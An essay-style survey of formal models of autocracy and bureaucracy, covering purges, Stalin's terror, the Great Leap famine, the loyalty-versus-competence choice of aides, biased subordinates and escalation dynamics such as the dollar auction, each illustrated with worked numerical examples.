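Evidence from other countries offers some support. Grau-Vilalta and colleagues cite work by Jingyuan Qian and Steve Bai on China's Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, in which former undercover agents, whom Mao mistrusted, purged more widely than veterans who had fought beside him. They also cite *Playing the Sycophant Card*, a 2024 article on Russia by Alexander Baturo, Nikita Khokhlov and Jakob Tolstrup, as evidence that subordinates benefit from signalling loyalty. Careers alone can't show that sycophancy helps officials, however, because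 those already in favour may both praise the leader more and last longer.

### Competing to carry out a wish

The Italian prefects did a job that the regime had already defined, whereas subordinates in Breton and Wintrobe's model of the Nazi bureaucracy propose the job themselves. Breton and Wintrobe were responding to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and claimed at his trial that he had only followed orders. Because orders were vague and rewards informal, a bureau had to take the initiative and trust its superiors to reward it later.

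Suppose two bureaus can each draft a plan with effort equivalent to 3 units, and the leader promises a favour worth 10 to the one whose plan he chooses. If each has an equal chance of being chosen and thinks the leader is 70 per cent likely to keep his word, a plan is worth 3.5 on average, so both draft one. If they think he is only 50 per cent likely to keep it, a plan is worth 2.5 when both draft, so they won't both do so. Even at 70 per cent, a third bureau would stay out because its chance of being chosen would be only one in three. A leader whom subordinates trust can therefore choose among plans he couldn't have written himself, without ordering anyone to draft them.

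If Breton and Wintrobe are right, Eichmann resembled an ambitious entrepreneur more than a cog, and the vagueness of his orders doesn't excuse him. But this kind of competition only brings bureaus' plans closer to what the leader wants, unless he also rewards them for going beyond it. It also requires that a bureau lose something when it falls from favour, and Volckart found that the economic agencies usually lost nothing.

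Fear can produce the same initiative. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites research by historian Paul Gregory on Stalin's Great Terror, when local officials competed for higher repression quotas out of fear for their own lives.

### Removing officials by their results

*Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton 2019) models a ruler with a very large number of subordinates. Some, called congruent, share her aims. The others may be opportunists who joined for the privileges, or hidden opponents. She can't tell them apart and sees only whether each one succeeds at his task. Before they start work, she decides how violent a purge will be, from simple dismissal to imprisonment in camps. Afterwards she decides how many of those who failed and how many of those who succeeded to replace, and each replacement is harder for her than the last.

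As long as only failures are at risk, an official's effort, which equals his chance of success, is

e = v + k(V + L)

Here v is the value an official places on success, k is the share of failed officials the ruler removes, V is the value of staying in office and L is the violence of the purge. Congruent officials value success more, so they work harder and fail less often. Failure is evidence that an official isn't congruent, so the ruler always removes failed officials first.

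Montagnes and Wolton illustrate the model with a ruler whose officials are one-third congruent, while two thirds of the possible replacements are. Success is worth 0.25 to congruent officials and nothing to the others. Solving the model with their values gives these results:

| Violence (L) | Officials who succeed | Failures removed | Successes removed | All officials removed | Congruent after the purge |
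|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 58% | 0% | 53% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 71% | 0% | 55% | 56% |
| 0.35 | 44% | 100% | 0% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 100% | 9% | 34% | 50% |

More violence always makes officials work harder. At first it also improves selection, because congruent officials respond more strongly to the threat and so make up a smaller share of those who fail. The remaining failures look worse to the ruler, who removes more of them, and this frightens everyone into working harder still. Montagnes and Wolton call this feedback the "pool makeup effect". Because of it, if purging becomes slightly easier for the ruler, the purge can become much larger and more violent.

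Once violence reaches about 0.32, the ruler removes every official who fails, and the feedback stops. Beyond that point, more violence frightens officials who don't share her aims into succeeding, so success is weaker evidence that an official shares them. Officials who do share her aims make up 59 per cent of the successes when violence is 0.2, but only 41 per cent when it is 0.7. There are also fewer failures to replace with better people, so selection gets worse while performance keeps improving.

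When violence reaches about 0.59, the ruler begins to remove successful officials as well as all those who fail. So few officials fail at this point that she loses little by replacing a few more, and a successful official is much less likely to be congruent than his replacement (41 against 67 per cent). Montagnes and Wolton quote Stalin's remark that saboteurs disguise themselves by exceeding the plan. The ruler removes successful officials only if the potential replacements are better than the current officials. Otherwise, once she is removing all the failures, more violence does not change selection.

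Montagnes and Wolton's model predicts that violent purges need not be large, whereas purges that simply got out of hand would presumably be both violent and large. Soviet purges in the 1930s each removed roughly 5 to 22 per cent of party members, while Mao's less violent campaigns between 1947 and 1965 removed 9 to 23 per cent. Montagnes and Wolton offer these rough figures as illustrations, not as a test of the model.

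The model requires the ruler to commit to the violence in advance, for example by building prison camps, because she gains nothing from cruelty once the work is done. It also assumes that she sees true results, so officials can't escape the purge by faking success.

In a later extension, *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?*, Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath (2025) assume that each official is either loyal or disloyal and either honest or corrupt, and that both traits are hidden. If the ruler can easily detect embezzlement, nobody embezzles during the anti-corruption campaign, so it doesn't reveal who is corrupt. They find that a mass purge then always raises the share of corrupt officials, and that the campaign spills over into an ideological purge.

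A purge could raise the share of corrupt officials if they work harder than honest ones to keep their posts, because they look forward to stealing again. Suppose half of 100 officials are corrupt, and 30 of the corrupt succeed but only 25 of the honest do. If the ruler replaces all 45 failures from a pool that is also half corrupt, on average 52.5 per cent of officials will be corrupt. This matters for China, where the party's discipline authorities filed more than a million cases in 2025, almost seven times as many as in the year Xi took office (Thomas and Wang, *Xi's Forever Purge*, 2026). *The accountability dilemma in mass purges* (2026) starts by observing that such campaigns in China and Vietnam have often brought bureaucratic inefficiency and economic decline, contrary to the prediction that purges make officials perform better.

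### Why a calculating ruler kills innocent people

Dictators use officials' results as evidence when deciding whom to purge. In a model of Stalin's terror by Paul Gregory, Philipp Schröder and Konstantin Sonin, a dictator with imperfect information about who his enemies are can rationally choose to kill many innocent people.

Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 are enemies of the dictator, and the police suspect 16 of them along with 98 of the other 980. A suspect then has a 14 per cent chance of being an enemy. If the dictator thinks that leaving an enemy free is ten times as bad as killing an innocent person, he will kill anyone who is more than 9 per cent likely to be an enemy. He therefore has all 114 suspects shot, including the 98 who are innocent.

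Local police chiefs who compete to look vigilant make the evidence even worse. If they name 196 innocent people instead of 98, a suspect's chance of being an enemy falls to 7.5 per cent, and a dictator who knew this would call off the shootings. If he believes the police are as careful as before, he has all 212 suspects shot. Montagnes and Wolton draw a similar conclusion about the Great Terror of 1936 to 1938, which they think may have helped to raise performance but was badly suited to finding the secret enemies whom Stalin's associates used to justify it.

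### What frightened officials did to the harvest

He and Wu studied how a purge affects the behaviour of its survivors. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which began in June 1957, the Chinese Communist Party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists". Criticism of the state's grain-purchasing policy was a main ground for the charge. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, and local officials competed to announce implausibly large harvests. Official statistics overstated that year's national grain output by 88 per cent.

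Exaggerated harvest reports led to larger seizures, because officials had to collect 80 to 90 per cent of the surplus they claimed. Suppose a county needs 200 kilograms of grain per person and harvests 250. If it reports the truth and the state takes 80 per cent of the surplus, 210 kilograms are left. If it reports 350, the state takes 120, leaving 130. The official minimum ration for an inactive adult in a city was 165 kilograms a year. From 1957 to 1959, the amount the state collected rose by 40 per cent while output fell by 13 per cent, and about 30 million people died in the famine that followed.

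He and Wu took the number of purge victims in 1,389 counties from local histories and compared how grain collection and death rates changed from 1954 to 1961 in counties with more and fewer victims. They controlled for population, weather, grain productivity and party membership, among other things. In a county with 226 victims instead of 55, officials were 11 percentage points more likely to leave people with less than 165 kilograms of grain, and the death rate in a famine year was about 28 per thousand instead of 26. Such a county was also about 2 points more likely to boast of a record harvest in the *People's Daily*, though this result is only weakly significant. Two earlier campaigns of repression, unrelated to grain policy, show no such link with the famine.

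Counties with more victims may have differed in other ways, so He and Wu also compared neighbouring counties on either side of the front line in the civil war. The party had already purged the areas it took early. In those it took later, it found about twice as many "rightists", and death rates in 1960 were higher. In this comparison, doubling the number of victims is associated with about 39 per cent more deaths, compared with about 4 per cent in the main comparison.

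A gap of that size suggests that the border comparison reflects more than the purge's effect. Officials in counties that the party took late probably had weaker revolutionary credentials and, like the Italian prefects without a party record, may have had more to prove even if nobody around them had been purged. The local histories tend to understate the number of victims, and many counties give no figure. He and Wu's checks suggest that these undercounts and omissions make their main estimates too low.

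The purge may also have put more zealous people into office, as in Montagnes and Wolton's model. He and Wu can't separate this effect from that of fear, but they think fear mattered more. The victims numbered less than 8 per cent of party members in the average county, officials often chose them arbitrarily to fill quotas, and counties with more victims did not replace their party secretaries more often.

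## Why rulers and managers choose loyal, biased or zealous subordinates

A purge can change how officials behave by frightening those who stay or by replacing those who go. The models so far mostly deal with the incentives of deputies the head of the tax office already has. When she chooses them herself, she may pass over the most able candidate because an able deputy could betray her or because a biased one would work harder.

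### Able aides and better offers

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed the danger of betrayal in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Summarising the argument in The Moscow Times (*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, 2013), one of them wrote that competent subordinates tend to notice a leader's weaknesses and change sides, so dictators generally prefer less competent, more loyal people. He called this a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

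Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, use a version with an explicit formula. A ruler faces a challenger and is vulnerable with probability q. She can take a costly precaution that always saves her, or do without it and lose power if she is vulnerable. She hires an aide, who reads the situation correctly with probability θ. If he sees danger, he can warn her or lie. A loyal aide whose ruler survives earns a wage w, and a liar whose ruler survives suffers a punishment π. If the ruler falls, the challenger pays the aide a reward R, whose size only the aide knows in advance. He lies if R is greater than

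R* = w + (w + π)(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five, an aide's wage is 1 and the punishment for a failed betrayal is 9. If an aide who is right 90 per cent of the time judges her vulnerable, there is a 69 per cent chance that she is, and he will betray her for any bribe above 5.4. If an aide who is right only 60 per cent of the time makes the same judgment, the chance is 27 per cent, and he will need a bribe above 27.7. The less accurate aide is harder to bribe because he is more afraid of having misjudged the situation, not because he is more honest.

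A more competent aide still has an advantage because he gives fewer false alarms. In the next table, the challenger's reward follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10.

| Aide is right | He lies when he sees danger | Ruler loses power | Ruler takes a needless precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 8.8% | 30% |
| 70% | 16% | 8.3% | 20% |
| 77% | 27% | 8.8% | 13% |
| 92% | 64% | 13.4% | 2% |
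| 100% | 90% | 18.1% | 0% |

Which aide she prefers depends on how bad losing office would be for her. If it would be twice as bad as taking a precaution, she does best with the aide who is right 92 per cent of the time. If it would be eight times as bad, she does best with the one who is right 77 per cent of the time. Egorov and Sonin prove the general result that a ruler with more to lose chooses a less competent aide.

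### Aides with nowhere else to go

An incompetent aide may also be loyal because nobody else would employ him. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models an aide who chooses how loyal to be. His loyalty affects the ruler's chance of survival, and if the ruler falls, a later ruler may hire the aide.

Suppose the job is worth 100 to either of two aides. If the ruler falls, the competent aide has a 60 per cent chance of a similar job under her successor, and the incompetent one has a 10 per cent chance. The competent aide therefore loses 40 on average if she falls, and the incompetent one loses 90. If each further cut in her annual risk of falling is harder to achieve than the last, the competent aide might reduce that risk by 4 percentage points and the incompetent one by 9. If the risk would otherwise be 20 per cent, the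 ruler lasts 6.3 years on average with the competent aide and 9.1 with the incompetent one.

If the competent aide brings in 30 a year and the incompetent one 22, the ruler can expect totals of 188 and 200 over her time in office. A ruler who values all years equally therefore hires the incompetent aide. One who values each year 10 per cent less than the year before gets 123 from the competent aide and 111 from the incompetent one, so she hires the competent one. This matches Zakharov's finding that rulers hire incompetent subordinates more often when they care more about the future. He also concludes that rulers who value economic performance have shorter tenures, so a long tenure does not show that the economy is well run.

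### When the aide is the threat

In both of these models somebody other than the aide overthrows the ruler. Spencer Pantoja, Scott Gehlbach and Zhaotian Luo assume that the aide wants the throne himself. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (2025), they point out that a coup may be his only way out, because a dictator may treat resignation as a betrayal and imprison or kill him. According to the abstract of a later version in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), competent aides have a further reason to attempt a coup, because they would be better at preventing coups once in power.

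Suppose power is worth 100, and a failed plotter gets nothing. To keep an aide from plotting, the ruler must pay him 100 times his chance of success. A dull aide adds 8 to the ruler's income, a middling one 30 and a brilliant one 45. The table shows what she keeps after paying him, with his chance of success in brackets.

| Ruler | Dull aide | Middling aide | Brilliant aide | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
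| Weak | −12 (20%) | −10 (40%) | −15 (60%) | Nobody |
| Able | 3 (5%) | 15 (15%) | 10 (35%) | Middling |
| Outstanding | 6 (2%) | 24 (6%) | 33 (12%) | Brilliant |

In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach names these three cases after Uganda's Idi Amin, who had no regular right-hand man; Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov; and Kemal Atatürk, who could rely on the talented İsmet İnönü. These historical examples illustrate the model but don't test it. The choice also depends on how much power is worth. If it were worth 300 in the example, the able ruler would also rule alone, because she would have to pay every aide more than he adds.

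### Threats that make competence worth the risk

A ruler with incompetent subordinates may lose power to a foreign army. In *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, Shih, Zhang and Liu model a regime that faces a series of crises, some of which the dictator can't handle herself. Any lieutenant with the right type of skill can handle a mild crisis, but a severe one destroys the regime unless he is highly skilled. Nobody knows how skilled a lieutenant is until he has handled a crisis, and each one he resolves gives him more political resources.

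Suppose half of all candidates are highly skilled and 40 per cent of crises are severe. An untested lieutenant then has a 20 per cent chance of losing the regime in the next crisis, and one known to be unskilled has a 40 per cent chance. The dictator therefore replaces the unskilled lieutenant at once. She keeps a proven one unless he is more than 20 per cent likely to overthrow her before the next crisis is over. Shih and colleagues conclude that when threats are existential and the dictator can purge, she always prefers a competent lieutenant. The lieutenant, in turn, may hold back from a coup because he needs the dictator's skills against other kinds of threat.

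This contradicts the loyalty models less than it seems to, because a crisis that destroys the regime also ruins the lieutenant. The challenger in Egorov and Sonin's model rewards betrayal, whereas the enemies in Shih and colleagues' model offer the lieutenant nothing. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* makes a similar point about armies, which can betray a ruler by staging a coup or by not defending her against an uprising. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save her. Only radical movements that threaten the whole elite make such an army loyal.

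### Why an employer may want a biased subordinate

Most managers have trouble getting people to work when they can't measure the work. Hiring someone who cares about the result may solve this, and the people who care most are often biased. Canice Prendergast argued in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) that bureaucrats should be biased, in favour of their clients in some agencies and against them in others.

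Suppose one in five doubtful refund claims at a tax office is false, and examining a claim takes effort that an inspector values at 5. An ordinary inspector gets satisfaction worth 15 from catching a cheat, an average of 3 per claim examined, so he doesn't examine any. An inspector who distrusts taxpayers gets 40, an average of 8 per claim, so he examines them all. The office saves 100 for each false claim he catches, or 20 per claim examined. Even if his suspicion leads him to reject some honest claims, and this costs the office an average of 8 per claim examined, it is better off with him. But the office can't rely on only such people applying, since Prendergast found that self-selection tends to attract both the people an employer most wants and those she least wants. The tax job would also appeal to people who want to wave their friends' claims through.

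Sean Gailmard and John Patty reached a related conclusion in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). In their model, officials can acquire expertise, but only some of them ("zealots") care about policy. Suppose the right tax rise is uncertain, with a variance of 9, and a deputy can learn it by studying. Only a zealot gains from knowing it, and only if the head lets him decide, but he will then set the rise 2 points higher than she would. Her expected loss, measured as a squared error, is 4 if he decides and 9 if she decides without the information, so she lets him decide. She would decide herself if he wanted a rise more than 3 points above the one she would choose.

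Gailmard and Patty conclude that a bureaucracy can be expert only if it is also politicised. Job security helps to create such a bureaucracy, because officials who may soon lose their posts have less reason to study, and those who stay are the ones who care about policy. The zealot's 2 points are distortion in the sense used for the tax office, although he says exactly what he thinks. His superior accepts this distortion in exchange for his knowledge.

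### Disagreement as a reason to look for evidence

In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik consider an adviser who, unlike a zealot, wants the same thing as his superior but holds a different opinion about the facts. He works harder to find information than a like-minded adviser would but reveals less of it, and they show that the extra effort makes him worth hiring.

Suppose the head expects the right rise to be 10, with a variance of 4, and the deputy can do a study with an error variance of 1, then show her the evidence or hide it. A deputy who shares her opinion expects the study to reduce her squared error from 4 to 0.8, a gain of 3.2. A deputy who expects the right rise to be 14 thinks her squared error will be 20 without the study. He expects the evidence to move her estimate towards his and reduce the error to about 1.4, a gain of 18.6. If a deputy needs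 an expected gain of more than 10 to justify the effort, only the second does the study.

If the head takes silence to mean that the deputy found nothing, he will hide any finding between 8 and 10, because it would lower her estimate, which he already considers too low or about right. By her reckoning, this raises her squared error from 0.8 to about 1, still far below the 4 she would have had with a deputy who agreed with her. Unlike Prendergast's yes-man, who looks for evidence of the head's opinion, this deputy looks for evidence that could change it, but only because his pay doesn't depend on agreeing with her.

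Disagreement can also discipline the superior. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar study a decision-maker who chooses a project and a subordinate who must carry it out. Suppose the steep and the modest rise are equally likely to be right, and the right choice is worth 10 to the office if it succeeds. The head's information is correct 80 per cent of the time, but she gets a private benefit of 4 from choosing the steep rise. Staff succeed 90 per cent of the time with a policy they like and 60 per cent with one they don't.

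If her staff like the steep rise, she chooses it whatever her information shows, and the office earns 4.5 on average. If they prefer the modest rise, she follows her information, because choosing the steep rise against the evidence would give reluctant staff a policy that is probably wrong. The office then earns 6. When she does choose the steep rise, the staff can also infer that she has good grounds for it. But if her information were right only 55 per cent of the time, she would choose the steep rise whatever it showed, and the dissenters' reluctance would reduce the office's earnings to 3. Landier and colleagues similarly find that dissent is most valuable when information is useful and uncertainty is high.

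A board that appoints staff for a chief executive can use this argument. A chief executive who appoints her own staff has less reason to, because in the example she gets more from people who like the steep rise (8.5 against 8).

### How repression leads to worse advice

Egorov and Sonin's 2026 paper models the choice of an aide as part of a longer process, which they call "degenerate autocracy". The winner of each power struggle decides whether to execute the loser. If she spares him, he will normally challenge her again. Executing him may give her a period without a challenger, but it also gives her a permanent reputation for repression.

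Repression reduces the immediate threat to a ruler but makes losing office more dangerous for her. Whoever overthrows a ruler with a history of executions fears that she would return and execute him, so he executes her. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 3. If she has spared her rivals, she can expect a quiet retirement and perhaps a comeback if she falls, which she values at 1, so her stakes (the difference between keeping and losing power) are 2. If she has executed a rival, she can expect to be killed, which she values at −5, so her stakes are 8.

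If a precaution costs 1 and the other figures are those in the first table, the ruler's third step is to replace the aide who is right 92 per cent of the time with the one who is right 77 per cent of the time. Betrayal, error and precautions then cost her 0.95 in each year with a challenger, up from 0.36. Repression is still worthwhile if it leaves her with a challenger in only 30 per cent of years, because her average yearly cost is then 0.29. It stops being worthwhile when she has a challenger in more than three years in eight.

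This calculation changes if every winner executes every loser. The ruler's stakes are then 8 whether or not she has killed anyone, so sparing a rival gains her nothing. Egorov and Sonin prove that such a repressive equilibrium always exists. An equilibrium without repression can also exist, and the range of conditions that allow it is wider when repression is less effective and execution is worse for the loser. They point out that rulers sometimes survived defeat. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of the 54 leaders held the office more than once.

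The loop runs only once because reputation in the model is either good or bad, so the quality of the aide falls once and then stays lower. In an earlier model, from 2015, Egorov and Sonin let the number of past executions matter, and the probability of another could then rise for a limited number of rounds. However, that model fixed the odds of winning in advance, so the ruler's choice of aide played no part in it.

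The equations support the last step, the disastrous decision, less well than the others. Egorov and Sonin write that appointing less competent subordinates raises the probability of a fatal policy mistake, but in the first table the frightened ruler loses power in 8.8 per cent of challenges and the relaxed one in 13.4 per cent. This would hold with other numbers too, because higher stakes give a ruler a reason to change aides only if the new one makes her less likely to fall. The frightened ruler does make more mistakes in total (22 per cent instead of 16), but the extra ones are needless precautions.

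The model produces disasters only with a further assumption, which Egorov and Sonin make informally. They assume that an aide who is bad at judging threats to the ruler also gives bad advice on other matters, including those in which he has nothing to gain by lying. Suppose the ruler is considering a war that has a 40 per cent chance of going badly, and attacks whenever her aide honestly thinks it will go well. She starts a disastrous war 3 per cent of the time with the abler aide and 9 per cent of the time with the other. The assumption is plausible, but it treats competence as a single trait. A ruler who didn't fear her general could choose a competent one even if she preferred a less able chief of security.

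The evidence for the leading example, that a botched process led to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, is thin. Egorov and Sonin call it anecdotal and draw it largely from journalism and books. They report that Vladimir Putin relied increasingly on old personal connections, gave high posts to as many as seven former bodyguards, and ignored expert advice that didn't support the war. In an earlier version of the paper, Egorov and Sonin (2023) expected that the war would very probably bring down the regime. In the 2026 version, they say that nobody can yet determine the war's outcome.

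Egorov and Sonin's other cases, such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and Argentina's of the Falklands, are all disasters. A test of the theory would also have to count repressive rulers who had loyal aides but avoided disaster, and rulers who had able aides but did not. Egorov and Sonin cite studies showing that bad policy becomes more common toward the end of authoritarian rulers' tenures, and that individual leaders do the most harm where nothing constrains them. These findings fit the loop, but also a simpler account in which old rulers gather power and stop listening.

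The loop also differs from an older idea that repression keeps rulers ignorant. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to Ronald Wintrobe, who argued in 1998 that repression makes an autocrat less secure by reducing information about discontent. Wintrobe's dictator can't find out what people think because they are afraid to say it, whereas Egorov and Sonin's dictator chose not to hire someone able to tell her.

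### When the behaviour comes with the person

In the earlier models, a deputy slants his report because he expects to gain by it, so changing the reward changes the report. Suppose two deputies both say 14. One has found 10 but wants a bonus. The other got the job because he has always believed in steep rises, and he sincerely thinks 14 is right. If the head switches to a flat salary, the first reports 10 and the second still says 14. The second would also say 14 if she kept her own opinion secret or collected the answers anonymously. She could correct for his bias if she recognised it, but if she hired him for his views, she probably thinks he is right.

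The effect also outlasts the superior who caused it. Suppose a tenth of the staff leave each year, and a head who likes steep rises fills every vacancy with a believer. After ten years, 65 per cent of the staff are believers. If her successor hires none, believers still make up 38 per cent after another five years, and more if they stay longer than their colleagues, as zealots do in Gailmard and Patty's model. Rewards may have decided who applied, who was hired and who stayed, but an observer who saw the new head change the bonus scheme and found the reports almost unchanged might conclude that rewards had never mattered.

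## Which conditions turn pandering into runaway escalation

People use the word "escalation" for four different processes. In one, a staff grows more extreme every year as it fills up with believers, although none of its members changes his mind. In the others, rivals outdo each other, neighbours give in one by one, or a leader grows ever surer of himself. Only the race between rivals can push a group's position further without limit.

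### Four processes that look alike

Suppose the average rise proposed by the deputies in the tax office climbs from 10 to 14 per cent over ten years. Every deputy may have moved gradually, from 10 to 11, then to 12 and so on, and they may all move again next year. Alternatively, the deputies may only ever have proposed 10 or 15, and the share who say 15 may have grown from nothing to 80 per cent, as the number of conformers grows in Kuran's model. The average can then reach 15 but can't pass it. Or the head may have replaced four fifths of the deputies with people who always believed in 15. In that case the average also stops at 15, unless she finds more extreme candidates.

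A head who mistakes her yes-men's echoes for independent findings grows more certain every year, without limit, even though her estimate stays at 6. After ten years, a sincere report of 10 would move her estimate only to 6.08, so honest advice no longer works as a check.

The most extreme proposal is a better guide to escalation than the average. When positions are moving, someone keeps proposing a higher figure than anyone has before, but when conformers multiply or believers replace doubters, the highest figure stays at 15.

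### How strongly people respond to one another

A simple test applies to any group whose members watch each other. Suppose each member's distortion is

x = a + b × (the average distortion of the others)

Here a is how far he would go alone, and b is how much he adds for each point by which his colleagues distort. Suppose a is 2 and everyone starts from honesty, then adjusts once a round:

| b | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Settles at |
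|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 19.1 | 200 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | Never |
| 1.1 | 12.2 | 31.9 | Never, and it speeds up |

If b is below 1, the group settles at a / (1 − b). If b is 1 or more, nothing in the model stops the escalation. After five rounds, a group that will stop at 200 looks almost the same as one that will never stop, so you can't tell from a short record of events which kind of process it is. It is more useful to shift one member's position and measure how far the others follow, which gives an estimate of b. This is much easier with AI agents than with officials.

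The value of b depends on the deputies' incentives. Suppose a deputy's first point of harshness is worth 2 to him, and each point his colleagues add on average raises the value of each of his own points by 0.5. His next point costs him as much as the number of points he has already added. He then adds 2 points plus half the others' average, and they all settle at 4. If taxpayers bear 40 per cent of the cost, the deputies settle at 20. If taxpayers bear half, b reaches 1 and harshness rises without limit.

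In the contest over lavish receptions, the prize was fixed, so passing the cost on to others multiplied the waste, but it stayed finite as long as the rivals paid something. Here, each deputy's zeal increases what his colleagues gain from their own, so shifting a modest part of the burden onto others can make a small, stable distortion grow without limit.

Escalation also depends on who watches whom. In 2006, Coralio Ballester, Antoni Calvó-Armengol and Yves Zenou worked out the general case for networks in which each person reacts to the people he is linked to. Such a group settles if the strength of each reaction, multiplied by a measure of how densely the links connect people, is less than 1. How far each person goes depends on his centrality, which counts all the chains of links that lead to him, giving longer chains less weight.

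Suppose each deputy would take a position of 2 on his own, and adds 0.2 points for every point in the position of each colleague he watches. If everyone watches three colleagues, they settle at 5, and if everyone watches four, at 10. If everyone watches five, their positions rise without limit, even though each deputy responds to each colleague as strongly as before. Now suppose sixteen deputies watch only the chief of staff, and he watches all of them. They settle at 6.7 and he settles at 23.3, although his motives are the same as theirs. If he left, each of the sixteen would fall back to 2. In this case, a superior who punished the most extreme person would pick the right one, but because of his place in the office, not his character.

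### When this year's record becomes next year's target

In the basic promotion contest, the deputies go 5 points too far at each new vacancy, always from the same starting point. The starting point changes if the head makes this year's best figure next year's target, which economists call a ratchet.

Suppose, as before, that each extra point improves a deputy's chance of promotion by an amount worth 2,000 euros to him, and costs him 400 euros times the number of points he has already added this year. He then adds five points a year, so a target that starts at 10 rises to 15, 20 and 25, and reaches 60 after ten years. The target can keep rising indefinitely as the contest is repeated, even though each year's increase is limited.

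The climb can stop if the cost of adding a point rises with the target's total distance from the right figure, not only with the size of this year's step. Suppose each point above 10 left over from earlier years raises the cost of the next point by 100 euros. The target then rises to 15, 18.75 and 21.6 in the first three years and eventually levels off at 30. If each old point adds 400 euros, the target stays at 15 from the first year on. So the climb continues without limit only where the excess from earlier years doesn't raise the cost to the person who adds the next point. This can happen because he never has to carry out what he announces, because other people bear the cost, or because he is new to the job.

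The borrowing prefecture in the growth contest shows runaway escalation, since each year's excess raises the base for the next until credit runs out. The growth targets of Chinese prefectures, by contrast, stayed a few points above the central target for years, which suggests that officials based them on the central target rather than on the previous year's highest bid.

Ratchets can also make people hold back, a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1980. If a deputy's own result sets his next target, a point that earns him 2,000 euros this year will cost him 2,000 next year if he is still in the post. If he has an even chance of leaving first, the point is worth only 1,000 euros on average, and he stops at 2.5 points. If he is sure to stay, he adds nothing. A ratchet therefore drives escalation mainly when people leave their posts quickly. Rivalry also weakens restraint,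 because a deputy who holds back gains nothing if his colleague sets the record anyway.

### Bidding for a dollar

In the dollar auction, which Martin Shubik described in 1971, an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder. Bids rise in steps of 5 cents, and everybody pays his own highest bid, including the losers. The game is a popular classroom experiment, and the bidding often goes above a dollar.

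Suppose two bidders for a dollar have reached 10 and 5 cents. The lower bidder has to commit another 10 cents to take the lead at 15, which is worth it if his rival has at least a 10 per cent chance of giving up. The calculation is the same at 5 dollars as at 5 cents, since neither bidder gets his earlier bids back by stopping. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) describes an equilibrium in which each bid draws a reply with a fixed probability, which is 90 per cent in this example.

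From 10 and 5 cents, the two bidders then have a 39 per cent chance of paying more than a dollar between them, and a 14 per cent chance that the winner alone pays more than a dollar. Shubik thought that bidders would spend more than the prize on average, but Ødegaard and Zheng prove that, counted from the start of the auction, they never do in equilibrium. In the equilibrium with the most bidding, somebody outbids the first bidder 95 per cent of the time, and the average total is exactly a dollar. In the one with the least, nobody does, and the first bidder gets the dollar for 5 cents. Average spending therefore never exceeds a dollar, but spending in a single auction has no limit, and a historian who studied one auction that reached 3 dollars might wrongly conclude that the rules made it inevitable.

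Psychologists and economists usually explain overbidding in classroom dollar auctions by spite or by the sunk cost fallacy, which is carrying on because one has already paid so much. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that rational bidders may simply fail to coordinate on one of the many equilibria. This could explain why some auctions run far past a dollar. If many auctioneers profit on average, though, it can't explain that, because no equilibrium in their analysis allows an average profit.

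Earlier theorists removed the escalation by giving all bidders the same known budget. In Barry O'Neill's 1986 example, bidders compete for one dollar, each has 2.50 dollars, and they can raise by any amount. A bidder who has reached 1.55 would pay another 95 cents to bid 2.50, which nobody can beat, so there is no point in topping him. A bidder who has reached 60 cents would likewise pay another 95 cents to get to 1.55, so an opening bid of 60 cents ends the auction, far below the budget.

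More rivals don't always make escalation worse. *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2022) adds a third active bidder, who may fall behind and later jump to the front. When he is three steps behind the leader, the second bidder pauses to let him decide whether the auction goes on. Solving the paper's equations for a dollar prize and 5-cent steps shows that, once the three are one step apart, they can expect to keep about 62 cents of the dollar between them, compared with 10 cents for two bidders locked in a duel.

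The saving grows with the number of rivals if they are close together in the bidding. *Dynamic Escalation in Multiplayer Rivalries* (Ødegaard and Zheng 2018) describes an equilibrium in which only the last bidder in line considers a new bid. With ten bidders, the last must commit 50 cents to take the lead, so he does it only half the time, and the ten together keep 50 cents. Ten rivals who spend on receptions in a Tullock contest keep only a tenth of the prize. But if the third bidder falls one step further back, this equilibrium is replaced by the duel.

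Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that a third party could soften the conflict between the two American parties, because a third bidder gives the second one a reason to pause. Horowitz's work on flank parties suggests the opposite, since a small extreme party can give a larger neighbour a reason to harden its line by taking its votes.

A superior has less reason to stop a race among subordinates when he benefits from the losers' efforts as well as the winner's. When Netflix offered a million dollars in 2006 for a better film recommendation program, it kept the rights to every entry, so it gained from the losing ones too. A ruler who enjoys praise is in a similar position to an auctioneer who collects every bid, because he enjoys the praise of those he doesn't reward as well.

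### Removing one condition at a time

The models share six conditions that seem to favour escalation, and an office where all six hold can be used to test each one. The head promotes the deputy who names the highest rise and dismisses the one who names the lowest. She adopts the winning figure as her next target and rarely checks the figures against the truth. There is no legal maximum, and taxpayers bear the cost of past rises. In this office the target climbs by 5 points a year, as in the ratchet example.

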